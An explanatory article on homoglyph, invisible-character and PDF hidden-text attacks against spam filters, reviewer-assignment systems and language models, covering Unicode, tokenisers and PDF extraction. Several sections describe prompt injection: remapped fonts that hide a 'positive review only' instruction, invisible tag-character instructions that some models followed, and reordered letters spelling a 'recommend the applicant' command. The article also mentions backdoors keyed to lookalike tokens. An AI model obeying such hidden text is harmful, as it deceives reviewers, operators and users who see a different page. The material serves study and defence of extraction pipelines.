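# Homoglyph and Hidden-Text Attacks on Text Feature Extractors

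## From a document to a feature vector

Homoglyph and hidden-text attacks alter a document so that software receives a different text from the one a person sees on the page. A homoglyph is a character that looks the same or nearly the same as another but has a different character code. Hidden text is text that software extracts from a file but a reader cannot see on the displayed page. Both attacks work against programs that classify, match or summarise documents, such as spam filters, search engines, plagiarism checkers and the language models behind chat assistants. These programs use a feature extractor to turn a document's text into numbers, called features. The full list of these numbers is the document's feature vector. An attacker can therefore change the vector by altering the file's text in ways a reader won't notice.

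*No more Reviewer #2*, by Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues, studies software that assigns conference papers to reviewers. It illustrates how the software works with the sentence "This paper shows that reviewing is attackable", which is enough to follow the whole path from document to feature vector.

### Codes, glyphs and the extracted string

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard behind almost all text on the internet, gives every character a number called a code point. The usual notation is U+ followed by a hexadecimal number, so Latin a is U+0061. Version 18.0 of the standard defines 172,808 characters. A glyph is a shape that appears on the screen or on paper, and a font is a collection of glyphs. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter that sets out the standard's design, limits the standard to characters and leaves glyphs to font makers. Letters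 from different scripts get different code points even when they look alike. For example, Cyrillic а is U+0430, although most fonts draw it the same way as Latin a.

A PDF describes finished pages, so it identifies each glyph by a code and gives a position at which to draw it. Wyatt (2022), in *Understanding UTF-8 in PDF 2.0*, calls it a very common misunderstanding that a PDF stores the text of its pages as Unicode. Allison (2022), in *Brief Overview of the Portable Document Format (PDF)*, saved "Hello World!" from Microsoft Word as a PDF and examined the drawing commands inside. The file used hexadecimal code 21 to draw the H, although that code means an exclamation mark in ordinary text. The code pointed to an H-shaped glyph in the font, which is all a screen or printer needs. For software that extracts text, the font also included a ToUnicode map, a table with an entry translating code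 21 into U+0048, the code point for H.

Suppose a program numbers the letters of the sample sentence in the same way, starting at hexadecimal 21 and adding one for each new letter. The file then stores "This" as 21, 22, 23, 24. A person still sees the word, but software that ignored the ToUnicode map and read the codes as ordinary text would get `!"#$`.

A text extractor does this translation and returns a string of Unicode characters. Some programs that write PDFs store no spaces, only a jump in position between words, so the extractor must infer the spaces from the widths of the letters. Allison gives "H ello world" as an example of a wrong guess. The extractor must also guess the reading order, because the drawing commands for a page can come in any order. *Complete Evasion, Zero Modification* (2025) says extractors follow the order of the commands in the file, whereas Allison says they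 typically sort the pieces of text by position on the page. The extractor used in the reviewer-assignment experiments, pdftotext, can do either, and its Debian manual lists reading order as the default and file order as an option.

Extraction can fail badly with no attacker involved. Allison ran pdftotext on a 2002 workshop paper that lacked proper Unicode mappings. People could read the page, but the extracted text was useless to a search engine. The ISO standard for PDF, in its clause *Extraction of Text Content*, says the software may choose a character of its own when every method of finding the Unicode value fails.

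Software could avoid much of this by working from an image of the page, as a person does, but it usually doesn't, in large part because of cost. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) examined how AI applications take in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, and found that text extraction was the dominant method. It was roughly a hundred times cheaper than rendering the document and giving the images to a model that can interpret them. Extracted text also preserves structure, such as the cells of a table, that applications use for indexing and search.

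### Word counts and subword tokens

Suppose the extractor returns the sample sentence intact. Autobid, the open-source assignment system in the study by Eisenhofer and colleagues, next splits the string into words and converts them to lower case. Then it stems them, cutting off endings so that related words become the same. "Shows" becomes "show", "reviewing" becomes "review" and "attackable" becomes "attack". Finally, it removes stop words, the very common words that reveal little about a document's subject. This removes "this", "that" and "is", leaving four stems: paper, show, review, attack.

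The simplest features are counts of these stems. A bag-of-words vector lists how often each stem in a fixed vocabulary occurs in the document. If the vocabulary is attack, cipher, network, paper, review and show, in that order, the sample sentence has the vector (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). The vector does not record word order. In a real system the vocabulary covers every stem in a large collection of papers, and Autobid passes the counts to a topic model, which summarises a document by the subjects its words suggest.

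Language models need word order, so they take a sequence of tokens as input. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes how tokenization developed. Early models looked up each whole word in a dictionary and replaced any missing word with a single "unknown" token. Many later models first break words into common fragments, or subwords, using algorithms such as Byte Pair Encoding and WordPiece. A model can then get some meaning from a word absent from its training data if the data included the word's parts.

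A subword vocabulary for the sample sentence might have ten entries, numbered in this order: this, paper, show, s, that, review, ing, is, attack, able. The sentence becomes the numbers 1 to 10. This pipeline keeps stop words and does no stemming, so word endings remain too. The model then replaces each number with an embedding, a list of numbers it learned in training.

Now change one character. Replace the first letter of "attackable" with Cyrillic а, and suppose that neither toy vocabulary contains that letter.

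| Stage | Original sentence | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Page | This paper shows that reviewing is attackable | Looks the same |
| Last word of the extracted string | attackable | [U+0430]ttackable |
| Stems found in the vocabulary | attack, paper, review, show | paper, review, show |
| Word counts | (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) |
| Tokens (0 = unknown) | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 0 |

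The word count drops by one and the rest of the vector stays the same. With tokens, the outcome depends more on the vocabulary. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which attacked systems for checking factual claims, notes that an altered word can become the wrong subwords or the unknown token. For instance, the Cyrillic letter might become a separate token, followed by odd fragments of the English word. Boucher and colleagues point out that even if the vocabulary has a token containing the lookalike, that token will be rare and its embedding probably poor. They also expect some damage to spread, since many language models interpret each token in the context of its neighbours.

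### What the attacker controls

The whole path fits into one line, in the notation of Eisenhofer and colleagues:

x = Φ(ρ(z))

Here z is the file, ρ is text extraction and preprocessing, Φ is the feature extractor and x is the resulting set of features. A person judges z as rendered on the screen and never sees ρ(z). The attacker aims to replace z with another file z′ that looks the same when rendered but gives different features x′ = Φ(ρ(z′)).

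An attack can make x and x′ differ by removing a feature or by adding one. The Cyrillic letter in the table removed a feature. To add one, an attacker can attach invisible alternative text to a visible word, so that an extractor returns the alternative text instead of the word. If the word "that" in the sample sentence carries the alternative text "cipher", the counts become (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1). No feature is lost, because "that" is a stop word and Autobid would have discarded it anyway. Alternative text can also remove features. An empty entry over "attackable" has the same effect on the counts as the homoglyph did. A homoglyph can only remove features from a bag of words, at least when the vocabulary has no misspelt or mixed-script entries.

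Stemming also affects the attacker, because "attacker" and "attackable" add to the same count. Altering either one lowers the count by one, but reducing it to zero means altering every word with that stem in the document. The attacker also cannot write x′ directly, because some feature vectors correspond to no sensible document and some parts of a document do not allow the necessary change. Eisenhofer and colleagues built their papers in LaTeX, a typesetting system common in the sciences, and could not use homoglyphs in program listings or hidden alternative text in captions and section titles.

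In the standard threat model (the list of assumptions about what an attacker can do), the attacker controls only the file. Liu and Ming (2026), who tested PDFs on commercial AI services in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, specify that the attacker has no access to the extractor, the model or the operator's standing instructions to it, and does not choose the user's question. The file arrives by an ordinary route, as a conference submission, an invoice or an email attachment. Li adds that the file is valid and opens normally.

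Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested one attacker with complete knowledge of the assignment system and another with only public information about the conference. Boucher and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot look inside the model but can submit as many inputs as needed and observe the outputs. Someone who can submit a paper only once has much less access than this.

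Li also assumes that the human reader looks at the document in its default view and does not search for hidden text or open the underlying code. Someone who compares the page with the program's output may well notice the discrepancy, but the attack does not need to fool that person. The danger is greatest when one person checks the document and another acts on the output, or when an organisation adds the file to a searchable collection and its contents affect the answers given to people who never open it.

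Visible edits can change features too. Writing "reveiwing" for "reviewing" removes the stem "review" just as a homoglyph would, and a synonym removes one stem and adds another. But Boucher and colleagues observe that spelling mistakes look out of place and that paraphrases often shift the meaning. Visible additions also introduce unwanted features, because a sentence written to get "cipher" into a paper contains other words that the extractor counts as well.

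Visible edits have the advantage that they can look innocent. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), on hiding the authorship of a text, classes misspelling as a human-like attack and homoglyph substitution as a non-human-like one. Eisenhofer and colleagues make a similar distinction based on deniability. An author can explain away a typing error or a strange choice of word. A Cyrillic letter inside an English word or a hidden box of text is much harder to explain. The invisible methods therefore allow large changes but leave clear evidence for anyone who looks.

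Prompt injection means placing text in a document so that a language model treats it as an instruction, and hidden text is one way to do this. Hidden text can also carry keywords for a matching system or a false claim for a model to repeat, without any instruction.

*CrackedPDFs* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting hidden instructions in PDFs. Liu and Ming planted harmless claims and checked whether they reached the model's answers, but did not test whether the model would obey a planted command. Li describes a case with no instruction or hidden text. A budget spreadsheet stores the total as 1,000,000, with a number format that makes Excel show figures in thousands. A manager opens the file, sees $1,000 and approves it. Several widely used extractors ignore the format, so the language model that summarises the budget receives a total of 1,000,000.

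## Lookalike and invisible characters

Putting a Cyrillic letter in "attackable" is one of many ways to change a string's code points without changing how it looks. Boucher's (2024) thesis *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, which extends *Bad Characters*, sorts these changes into four classes: homoglyphs, invisible characters, reorderings and deletions. Most of these changes use characters that Unicode includes for good reasons.

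### Why one visible string has many encodings

Unicode's designers tried to avoid duplicates within each script by giving a letter one code point whatever the language, so French, German and English all share U+0059 for Y. The Unicode Consortium accepts that Latin o, Cyrillic о and Greek omicron look almost the same in most fonts, but it encodes them separately because they belong to different scripts and because many older character sets already distinguished them. Merging lookalikes would also break ordinary operations such as converting text to lower case. The Unicode Consortium's *Security Issues FAQ* points out that Latin B becomes b in lower case, while the identical-looking Greek Beta becomes β. Software with a single code for both capitals could not tell which to produce.

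An accented letter can often be stored in two ways. Ü, for example, can be the single code point U+00DC or a plain U followed by a separate character for the two dots. Unicode treats these encodings as equivalent, and normalisation rewrites one as the other. Unicode does not treat homoglyphs this way, and Moe and Roald (2026) explain in *Stringalign* that normalisation cannot reduce them to the same code point. The word "attack" with a Cyrillic а is therefore a valid string that stays distinct from the Latin spelling.

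Unicode also includes invisible characters that control layout. Computers store text in logical order, roughly the order in which it was typed, and display software works out where each character goes. When a line mixes Arabic with English, the software sometimes needs explicit instructions, which are also stored as characters. The Unicode Consortium never removes a character, so even rarely used controls remain valid.

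### Homoglyphs in web addresses and spam

Lookalike characters first caused trouble in web addresses. The earliest case Boucher found dates from July 2000, when scammers sought PayPal users' passwords through an address with a capital I in place of the final l. *The Homograph Attack*, published by Gabrilovich and Gontmakher in February 2002, describes how they registered a copy of Microsoft's domain name that included Russian letters. At the time, most browsers needed extra software to open such an address. After browsers added their own support, Johanson (2005) reported the weakness to the vendors and published it. Opera replied that its implementation was correct and would not change, while Mozilla began work on a long-term solution. Most browsers now convert such a name to Punycode, a spelling in basic Latin characters that exposes the substitution.

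A lookalike address tricks a person into taking one site for another. In spam, lookalike characters keep software from detecting a word that a person can still read. Homoglyphs work against a feature extractor in the same way. Liu and Stamm (2007) describe spammers who replaced letters at random to hide blacklisted words from filters. *Spammers take advantage of Unicode normalisation to hide URLs* (Pardo and Johnston, 2011) reports a low but steady number of messages with lookalikes in their links. In 2014 Google began adapting Gmail's filters to handle lookalike characters. The examples in The Register (2014) include a Myanmar letter and a Gujarati zero that both look like the letter o.

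According to the consortium's FAQ, lookalike characters account for only a small proportion of phishing, because most scammers rely on persuasion or on misleading names in plain English.

### The word "attack" in a paper

Suppose a security paper uses the word "attack" 12 times, and in 5 of them its author replaces the first letter with Cyrillic а. UTF-8, the most common way to store Unicode text as bytes, uses one byte for a basic Latin letter and two for a Cyrillic one, so each altered word grows from six bytes to seven.

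| Word | Code point of first letter | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| attack | U+0061 | 61 74 74 61 63 6B |
| [U+0430]ttack | U+0430 | D0 B0 74 74 61 63 6B |

A program that counts words now finds "attack" 7 times instead of 12, along with 5 copies of a word outside its vocabulary. It either drops those 5 or adds them to a general count of unknown words. If a program instead builds its vocabulary from the documents themselves, [U+0430]ttack gets its own place in the vector, with a count of 5, and matches only documents with the same swap. The author can also vary the misspelling, since three of the six letters (both a's and the c) have Cyrillic lookalikes, enough to make seven different unknown words. Many other characters have lookalikes too. The consortium's confusables table covers 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*.

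A subword tokeniser may still recover part of the word. Suppose its vocabulary has tokens for "attack", "tt", "ack" and the Cyrillic letter. The 7 intact words take one token each and the 5 altered words take three each, so the 12 occurrences produce 22 tokens, 15 of them fragments. If the vocabulary lacks the Cyrillic letter, a WordPiece tokeniser typically replaces each altered word with the unknown token, which gives 12 tokens, 5 of them unknown.

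A byte-level tokeniser starts from the 256 possible values of a byte, so it can encode any text without an unknown token. In the simplest version, every byte is a token, and the 12 occurrences of "attack" go from 72 tokens to 77. Each altered word keeps five of its six original bytes. Many large language models use a version that merges common runs of bytes into longer tokens, so "attack" is probably one token and the altered word breaks into several, much as it does with a subword tokeniser.

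A model with a byte-level tokeniser always receives a distinct code for the Cyrillic letter and can learn from its training data that the letter often stands in for a, which a word counter can't learn. But a byte-level tokeniser doesn't protect a model by itself. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of AI-written text built on RoBERTa, a language model with a byte-level tokeniser. The detection rate fell from 100% to 59% at a substitution rate of 20%. The paper attributes the fall to rare or unknown tokens, and rare tokens are the likelier cause given RoBERTa's tokeniser.

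### Invisible characters

The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* defines many invisible characters. The zero-width space (U+200B) marks a possible word or line break in languages written without visible spaces between words, such as Thai and Khmer. The zero-width joiner (U+200D) and non-joiner (U+200C) control whether neighbouring letters connect. Invisible characters can change a word's meaning. For example, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives a Persian word that means "names of" without a non-joiner and "a letter" with one.

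Attackers can choose from many invisible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the 235 code points in Unicode's Control and Format categories in a terminal, a text document and a data file, and found that 130 had no visible effect.

Inserting an invisible character into 5 of the 12 occurrences of "attack" again lowers the count to 7. A program that follows Unicode's word-breaking rules splits the word at a zero-width space, leaving "att" and "ack". It ignores a zero-width joiner or non-joiner when finding word boundaries, so the altered word stays in one piece but no longer matches "attack". A program that splits only at ordinary spaces gets one unknown word in every case.

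According to Boucher, an invisible character between two words becomes an unknown token in a language model and leaves the words intact. An invisible character inside a word may also break the word into shorter pieces.

All this assumes the software keeps the character. The consortium says searches and spell-checkers should normally filter out joiners and non-joiners. An extractor that did so would count all 12 occurrences. But the consortium also warns against removing them blindly from text in Indian scripts, where they can distinguish one spelling from another.

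### Direction and deletion controls

Unicode has twelve characters for controlling the direction of text. Most settle cases that the standard display rules leave unclear, such as punctuation between an English phrase and a Hebrew one. Two, called overrides, force all following characters to run in one direction. In Boucher's example, the file for a payment instruction contains an override followed by the digits 4321, and the page shows "account 1234". A translation system that worked from the stored text returned a French sentence with account 4321.

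Nested controls allow more complicated rearrangements. Boucher gives an algorithm that produces 2ⁿ⁻¹ stored orders for a string of n characters, all of which look the same. For "cipher", with six different letters, that is 32 of the 720 possible orders. A word counter reads the stored order, so it misses a scrambled word. A language model receives the scrambled letters and the controls, which it treats like other invisible characters.

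Deletion controls are older than Unicode and come from teletype machines and punched tape. A backspace (U+0008) makes the display erase the previous character, and a carriage return can move the cursor to the start of the line so that new text overwrites what is there. If the file contains "atz", a backspace and "tack", a display that processes the backspace shows "attack", but the feature extractor still receives the z.

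Boucher says that deletion works much the same on most platforms, but the standard doesn't require this. It leaves the meaning of most control codes, including backspace, to each application, and it lists carriage return among the characters that can mark a new line. An application that ignores the backspace would show the extra letter. Most systems also leave erased text out of the clipboard, so Boucher concludes that the attacker generally has to submit the encoded text directly instead of relying on someone to paste it.

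Both kinds of control character work better in emails, web pages and plain text than in PDFs. A PDF gives a position for each glyph, so the viewer doesn't need to rearrange or erase anything.

### Tag characters

The invisible characters in Unicode's Tags block (U+E0000 to U+E007F) can spell out a whole message. The block contains 97 characters, nearly all of them copies of ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Adding a character's ASCII code to U+E0000 gives its tag version, so c (U+0063) becomes U+E0063. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), virtually no font draws tag characters.

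The Unicode Consortium created the Tags block so that plain text could carry labels for its language. It discouraged this use from version 5.1 of the standard, but later used the characters to build certain emoji, such as the flag of Scotland. Only one of the block's 97 characters is deprecated, although some recent papers still describe the whole block that way.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) compares tag characters with a code that writes each letter as eight binary digits, using one zero-width character for 0 and another for 1. Tags are more compact, since hiding "cipher" takes 6 of them (24 bytes in UTF-8, at four bytes each) and 48 characters in the binary code. The last byte of each tag also depends directly on the original letter, and this regular pattern may make tags easier for a language model to learn.

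A model can receive a hidden message without reading it. *On Seeding Watermarks* cites reports since 2024 that several leading models read tags as ordinary text and follow instructions written in them. Graves found that models followed such instructions much less often under ordinary conditions. Each test gave a model a trivia question with a hidden instruction to give a different answer. None of the five models followed the hidden text more than 1.1% of the time when it had no hint and could not run code. When the models could run Python but still had no hint, the rates were between 0 and 11%.

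Hints made a large difference. When the models were told which code points to look for and could run code, Claude Opus 4 followed the tag messages every time, while GPT-5.2 almost never followed them but followed about 70% of the binary messages. Graves treats these higher figures as a measure of what models can decode, since an attacker who controls only a document cannot add hints to the operator's instructions. Newer models have since replaced all five models tested, so the rates are a weak guide to current systems.

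### Removing features and adding them

A homoglyph usually can't add a feature of the attacker's choice, because the altered word must still look like the original. In many fonts, however, "rn" looks like "m", so a file can store "modem" where a reader sees "modern", and both are real words. A vocabulary that covers several languages allows a few more such substitutions. For example, replacing all three letters of "cop" with Cyrillic lookalikes produces the Russian word for litter. Something similar happened by accident when Boucher entered "paypal" into Google Translate with Cyrillic а in place of Latin a, and the Russian output was "папа", meaning father.

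An attacker who also controls the training data can do more, though this requires far more access than submitting a document. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) describes how to train a model to respond to the unusual tokens that lookalikes produce, so that the attacker can use them as a signal.

The other methods can deliver text the attacker chose, with different restrictions. A zero-width space can expose a shorter word inside a longer one, such as "table" in "notable". Reordering can produce an anagram, so the page shows "parts" while the file contains "strap". Deletion controls can deliver any word, provided the display erases it. Tag characters can also carry any text, but a word counter does not count a tagged "cipher" as "cipher", so they are useful mainly against language models.

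The table assumes that the software passes every character on to the feature extractor.

| Change | Word counts | Subword tokens | Byte-level tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyph | Known word becomes an unknown one | Unknown token, or rare token and fragments | Different bytes for one letter |
| Invisible character inside a word | Known word disappears; pieces may appear | Unknown or rare token, often with fragments | Extra bytes inside the word |
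| Direction controls | Words follow the stored order | Tokens follow the stored order, with extra tokens for the controls | Bytes follow the stored order, with extra bytes for the controls |
| Deletion controls | Erased letters still count | Erased letters still produce tokens | Erased letters and controls both remain |
| Tag characters | No known word appears | Unknown tokens, or a message if the vocabulary includes tags | Four bytes for each hidden character |

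### Fonts, software and mixed scripts

Cyrillic а passes for Latin a only if the font draws the two alike, and Boucher notes that font designers don't have to do this. If the font has no Cyrillic letters, the display may use one from another font, where the shape or weight can differ slightly, or show an empty box. *Data Provenance Auditing* also warns that some of its 130 invisible characters may appear as a mark or a gap in other browsers and editors.

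Software can also remove lookalike or invisible characters before the text reaches the feature extractor. Boucher put 1,000 invisible characters into a chapter title of the thesis and cautions that some PDF viewers remove them. Retyping a phrase instead of copying it also removes them. Other programs reveal these characters, for example when a spell-checker underlines a word that looks correct.

Language models can sometimes identify the original character behind a lookalike. Ordinary text often mixes scripts, as when an Arabic sentence includes the abbreviation RSS, so a model trained on large amounts of web text has encountered different alphabets side by side. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes an attempt to write homework questions that students could read but chatbots could not. The most popular models recognised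 many homoglyphs and restored the original character. A further search for lookalikes that people could read easily but models could not identify turned up one for the digit 7 that Gemini failed to recognise. Some of the other candidates looked quite different from a normal 7, so an attacker who avoids the lookalikes that models know may have to use ones that readers notice.

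## PDF text that differs from the visible page

A PDF can display one word and pass a text extractor a completely different one. This gives an attacker more freedom than lookalike and invisible characters, which alter a few codes in a string and rely on the result looking the same. Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) called the PDF attack content masking in *PDF Mirage* and demonstrated it on reviewer-assignment systems, plagiarism checkers and search engines.

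### Two routes through the file

A PDF viewer uses each stored code to find a glyph, while a text extractor uses the same code to look up a character, usually in the ToUnicode map. The viewer can ignore the map and the extractor can ignore the glyph's shape, so a false entry can change the visible page or the extracted text without affecting the other.

PDF separates extracted text from displayed text by design. The ISO clause *Extraction of Text Content* explains that software sometimes needs a text's meaning rather than its appearance, for example to search a document, index it or export it to another format. Liu and Ming note that PDF predates language models and that the standard does not require the extracted text to match the displayed text.

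The standard comes close to such a rule for alternative text. A passage quoted in WebAIM's *E-mail List Archives* requires this text to be equivalent to what a person would see. But the requirement applies to whoever creates the file, and an attacker can ignore it. The PDF Association's *Well-Tagged PDF (WTPDF)* (2024), a stricter specification from the format's industry body, calls for machine-readable text in a logical reading order. It also sets no rules for the software that processes the file.

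An extractor usually looks for the character behind a code in this order:

1. The font's ToUnicode map, if it has one.
2. The font's encoding, which pairs each code with a named glyph. A public list then gives the code point for each name, so a glyph named "eacute" becomes é. Some fonts for Chinese, Japanese and Korean use published tables of numbered characters instead.
3. The raw code, treated as if it were already a code point.

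The third step is common but not required, since the standard does not specify what software should do at that point. For example, MonkeyBread Software's *DynaPDF Manual* describes a PDF library that falls back on an old Windows character set, code page 1252, when a symbol font has no ToUnicode map.

Alternative text bypasses all three steps. It covers a whole stretch of the page, and an extractor that uses it skips the codes underneath.

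Liu and Ming searched systematically for ways that the text extracted from a PDF can differ from the text on the visible page. They used a machine-readable model of the PDF standard to generate 532 groups of test files, then ran the files through several PDF programs. In 72 of the groups, the programs extracted different text from the same file. After merging cases with the same cause and dropping unreliable ones, they were left with 25 distinct methods, which they sorted into four families.

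| Family | Methods | Page shows | Extractor may return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations that override the visible text | 3 | SAFE | FRAUD |
| Text that is present but not visible | 11 | attack | attack cipher |
| Text stored out of reading order | 3 | A B C D E F | A C E B D F |
| Fonts with missing data | 8 | ABC | CAB |

### False maps and remapped fonts

ToUnicode maps make ordinary PDFs searchable and also handle ligatures, which are single glyphs that join two or more letters. In the standard's example, one code draws a joined ff, and the map converts that code to two separate f's.

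An attacker can put a false entry in the map. Suppose the sample sentence "This paper shows that reviewing is attackable" uses the font from the first section that numbers its letters from hexadecimal 21, so code 26 draws the letter a. If the attacker changes that code's entry from a to o, the page looks the same, but an extractor returns "This poper shows thot reviewing is ottockoble". The counts for "paper" and "attack" fall to zero.

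Each entry in a font's map affects every use of its code in that font. An attacker who wants to alter "attackable" but not "paper" therefore has to set "attackable" in a second font with its own map. The standard allows an entry to hold up to 512 bytes, enough for 256 ordinary characters, so in principle a single visible full stop could add a whole sentence to the extracted text.

A remapped font produces a similar mismatch from the other side. Here the stored codes spell the false text in the usual way, and the attacker changes the shapes that the font draws for them. Suppose the file stores "cipher" and the page should show "review":

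| Stored letter | c | i | p | h | e | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glyph drawn | r | e | v | i | e | w |

One font is enough here because "cipher" has six different letters. Storing "review" and showing "cipher" would take two fonts, since the first e would have to look like an i and the second like an e. The two texts also need the same number of characters, unless the font includes blank glyphs for the extra ones.

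Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, used a remapped font to test language models as peer reviewers. A person saw ordinary words such as "copyright information" at the top of each paper, while an extractor returned an instruction to give only a positive review. The team chose font remapping over white text and zero-width characters because the visible words look legitimate and nothing appears to be missing.

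An extractor that ignores ToUnicode maps recovers the true words behind a false map if the visible text uses ordinary letter codes. Ignoring the map does not help against a remapped font, because the stored codes are themselves false. Software also cannot simply reject unfamiliar fonts, because programs that create PDFs routinely embed a cut-down font containing only the letters a document uses, often with its own letter codes.

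### Alternative text over visible words

PDF has two entries for alternative text. Alt holds a description, such as a sentence about a photograph, while ActualText holds a replacement for the content it covers. The PDF Association's *Document interchange*, a set of corrections to the standard, dates ActualText to PDF 1.4.

Some words visible on a PDF page have no extractable text unless an ActualText entry supplies it. In the PDF Association's *G2_05 Graphics representing text correctly tagged*, the word "paragraph" is a drawing with no letter codes for an extractor to read, so an ActualText entry provides the word for screen readers, search and copying. The PDF Association's *Use of ActualText on Figure structure elements* (2026) covers similar cases, including a heading that exists only as an image.

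Sometimes the replacement text in a PDF's ActualText entry should differ from what the page shows. Under older German spelling rules, "Drucker" (printer) became "Druk-ker" when it broke across two lines. VeryPDF's *Document Interchange*, a copy of part of Adobe's PDF manual, shows how to set "c" as the replacement for the visible "k-". An extractor then joins "Dru", "c" and "ker" into the correct word. In a message to a W3C mailing list, Adobe's Andrew Kirkpatrick recommends ActualText for text whose appearance does not match its meaning.

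Alt entries can differ even more from the visible page. W3C's *Providing replacement text using the /Alt entry for links in PDF documents* describes how to give screen-reader users more informative words than a link's visible text. A program that rejected every mismatch between alternative text and the page would therefore reject files that follow accessibility advice. Ignoring ActualText would also cause errors, because the program would return "Druk-ker" and miss the drawn word "paragraph".

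The alternative text that added "cipher" to the sample sentence in the first section is what Eisenhofer and colleagues call a hidden box. They created their boxes with a LaTeX accessibility package, and each box can hold any number of words.

The table applies hidden boxes to the sample sentence. The counts are for attack, cipher, network, paper, review and show, in that order.

| Word under the box | Alternative text | Extracted string | Word counts |
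|---|---|---|---|
| No box | None | This paper shows that reviewing is attackable | (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) |
| that | cipher network | This paper shows cipher network reviewing is attackable | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| paper | cipher network | This cipher network shows that reviewing is attackable | (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1) |
| attackable | Empty | This paper shows that reviewing is | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) |
| attackable | cipher network | This paper shows that reviewing is cipher network | (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |

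Each box must cover a visible word, which the extractor then no longer returns. Covering "paper" adds the two new words but also lowers the count for "paper", which the attacker may not want. Covering "that" avoids this problem because it is a stop word. The attacker could also cover "paper" and repeat it in the alternative text, but using a stop word makes this unnecessary.

If the attack also calls for removing a word, the program by Eisenhofer and colleagues puts the new text over that word, as in the last row of the table, so one box both removes the old word and adds the new text. The program uses a stop word only when there is nothing to remove.

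Stop words lose their advantage when the target is a language model, because it receives the whole string in order. "This paper shows cipher network reviewing is attackable" is an odd sentence, and the model may interpret the neighbouring words differently. An attacker would do better to replace a complete phrase with another that fits. In Liu and Ming's example, the page shows "SAFE" and the alternative text is "FRAUD". When they applied alternative text to single characters, some extractors returned only part of the replacement or inserted stray spaces.

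Missing spaces in ActualText entries can also change word counts. According to VeryPDF's copy of the Adobe manual, ActualText substitutes for characters, so software should assume no word break between consecutive entries. If one entry contains "cipher" and the next contains "network", with no space in either, an extractor that follows this rule returns "ciphernetwork", and a word counter would find neither word.

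The main limit on the method is that extractors are not required to use alternative text, and many ignore it. Liu and Ming list ActualText among 14 methods with no counterpart in the earlier attacks they surveyed, but Eisenhofer and colleagues had already used invisible alternative text in 2023.

### Text that the page does not show

The simplest approach is to add invisible words and leave the visible ones unchanged. Many extractors read the drawing commands without checking whether the resulting text is visible. Liu and Ming's largest family, with 11 methods, relies on this.

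| Means of hiding | What the file contains | Ordinary use of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering mode | Letters that the viewer does not paint, or uses only as a mask | Searchable scans; pictures cut to the shape of letters |
| Colour | White letters on white, or fully transparent letters | White headings on a dark background; faint watermarks |
| Size | Letters with almost no size, height or width | Narrow or small lettering |
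| Position | Letters beyond the edge of the page or outside the visible part of a region | Cropped pages and illustrations |
| Covering | Letters underneath a later image or block of colour | Overlapping elements in a design |
| Layers | Letters in a layer that is switched off | Optional labels on a plan or map |

An extractor cannot identify hidden text just by checking for white, because the same command sets the colour of a hidden keyword and of a white heading on a blue banner. It also has to know what is behind the letters. Text hidden under an image is harder still to detect, because the image comes later in the file, after the extractor has read the text.

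A scan is a picture, so software uses OCR to recognise the words and places them over the picture as invisible text. The PDF Association's *Glossary of accessibility terminology in PDF* describes this as a common way to make scans selectable and accessible. An extractor that dropped all invisible text would return nothing from such a page.

The glossary also lists correcting OCR errors as a use of ActualText, although Kirkpatrick insists in the message that it should never hold OCR results. These positions are compatible if the invisible layer holds the recognised text and ActualText holds only the corrections. Either way, a careless scan can contain wrong words without an attacker.

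On a normal page, hidden text can only add features, because the visible words are still stored as text. Writing "cipher" in white raises the count for "cipher" but doesn't change the count for a visible word such as "attack". On a scanned page, the invisible text layer is usually the only text an extractor can find, so an attacker who edits it can remove or replace any word without changing the scanned image.

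People sometimes create hidden text by accident when they try to redact a document. A black rectangle over a name hides it on the page, but the name remains in the file and an extractor can recover it. In his talk *Invisible Ink*, Wermelinger (2025) points out that the PDF standard requires redaction software to remove all traces of the selected content. Even well-designed software can miss copies in places such as page thumbnails, comments and ActualText entries.

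### Text stored out of order

An extractor can produce false text from a PDF even when every word is visible and correctly encoded, because the drawing commands can come in any order. According to the PDF Association's glossary, the drawing order is meant to make the page look right. For instance, a background element must be drawn before anything that overlaps it.

Suppose a page shows this table of decisions:

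| Applicant | Decision |
|---|---|
| Smith | Accept |
| Jones | Reject |

An attacker could store the entries in the order Smith, Reject, Jones, Accept and give each one the position it has above. An extractor that follows the order of the file would return "Smith Reject Jones Accept", which reverses both decisions. A word counter would give the same result for either order, but a language model might report that Jones was accepted.

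Liu and Ming illustrate this family with a grid of two columns and three rows. A person reads across the rows, from A to F, but the file stores the whole left column before the right one, so an extractor that follows the file returns A, C, E, B, D, F. The order alone is poor evidence of intent, because ordinary software can also write a table column by column. For a newspaper page, reading down each column would be correct.

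By positioning letters individually, the attacker can change the words themselves. Wermelinger's example is "raptor" and "parrot", which have the same six letters, so a PDF can store one word and display the other. He applies the same idea to a line in a job application about experience with "prompt engineering in large scale systems". The line contains enough letters to spell an instruction to ignore other prompts and recommend the applicant, and the leftover letters form nonsense words. An extractor that returned the letters in stored order would output the instruction, although every letter is visible on the page.

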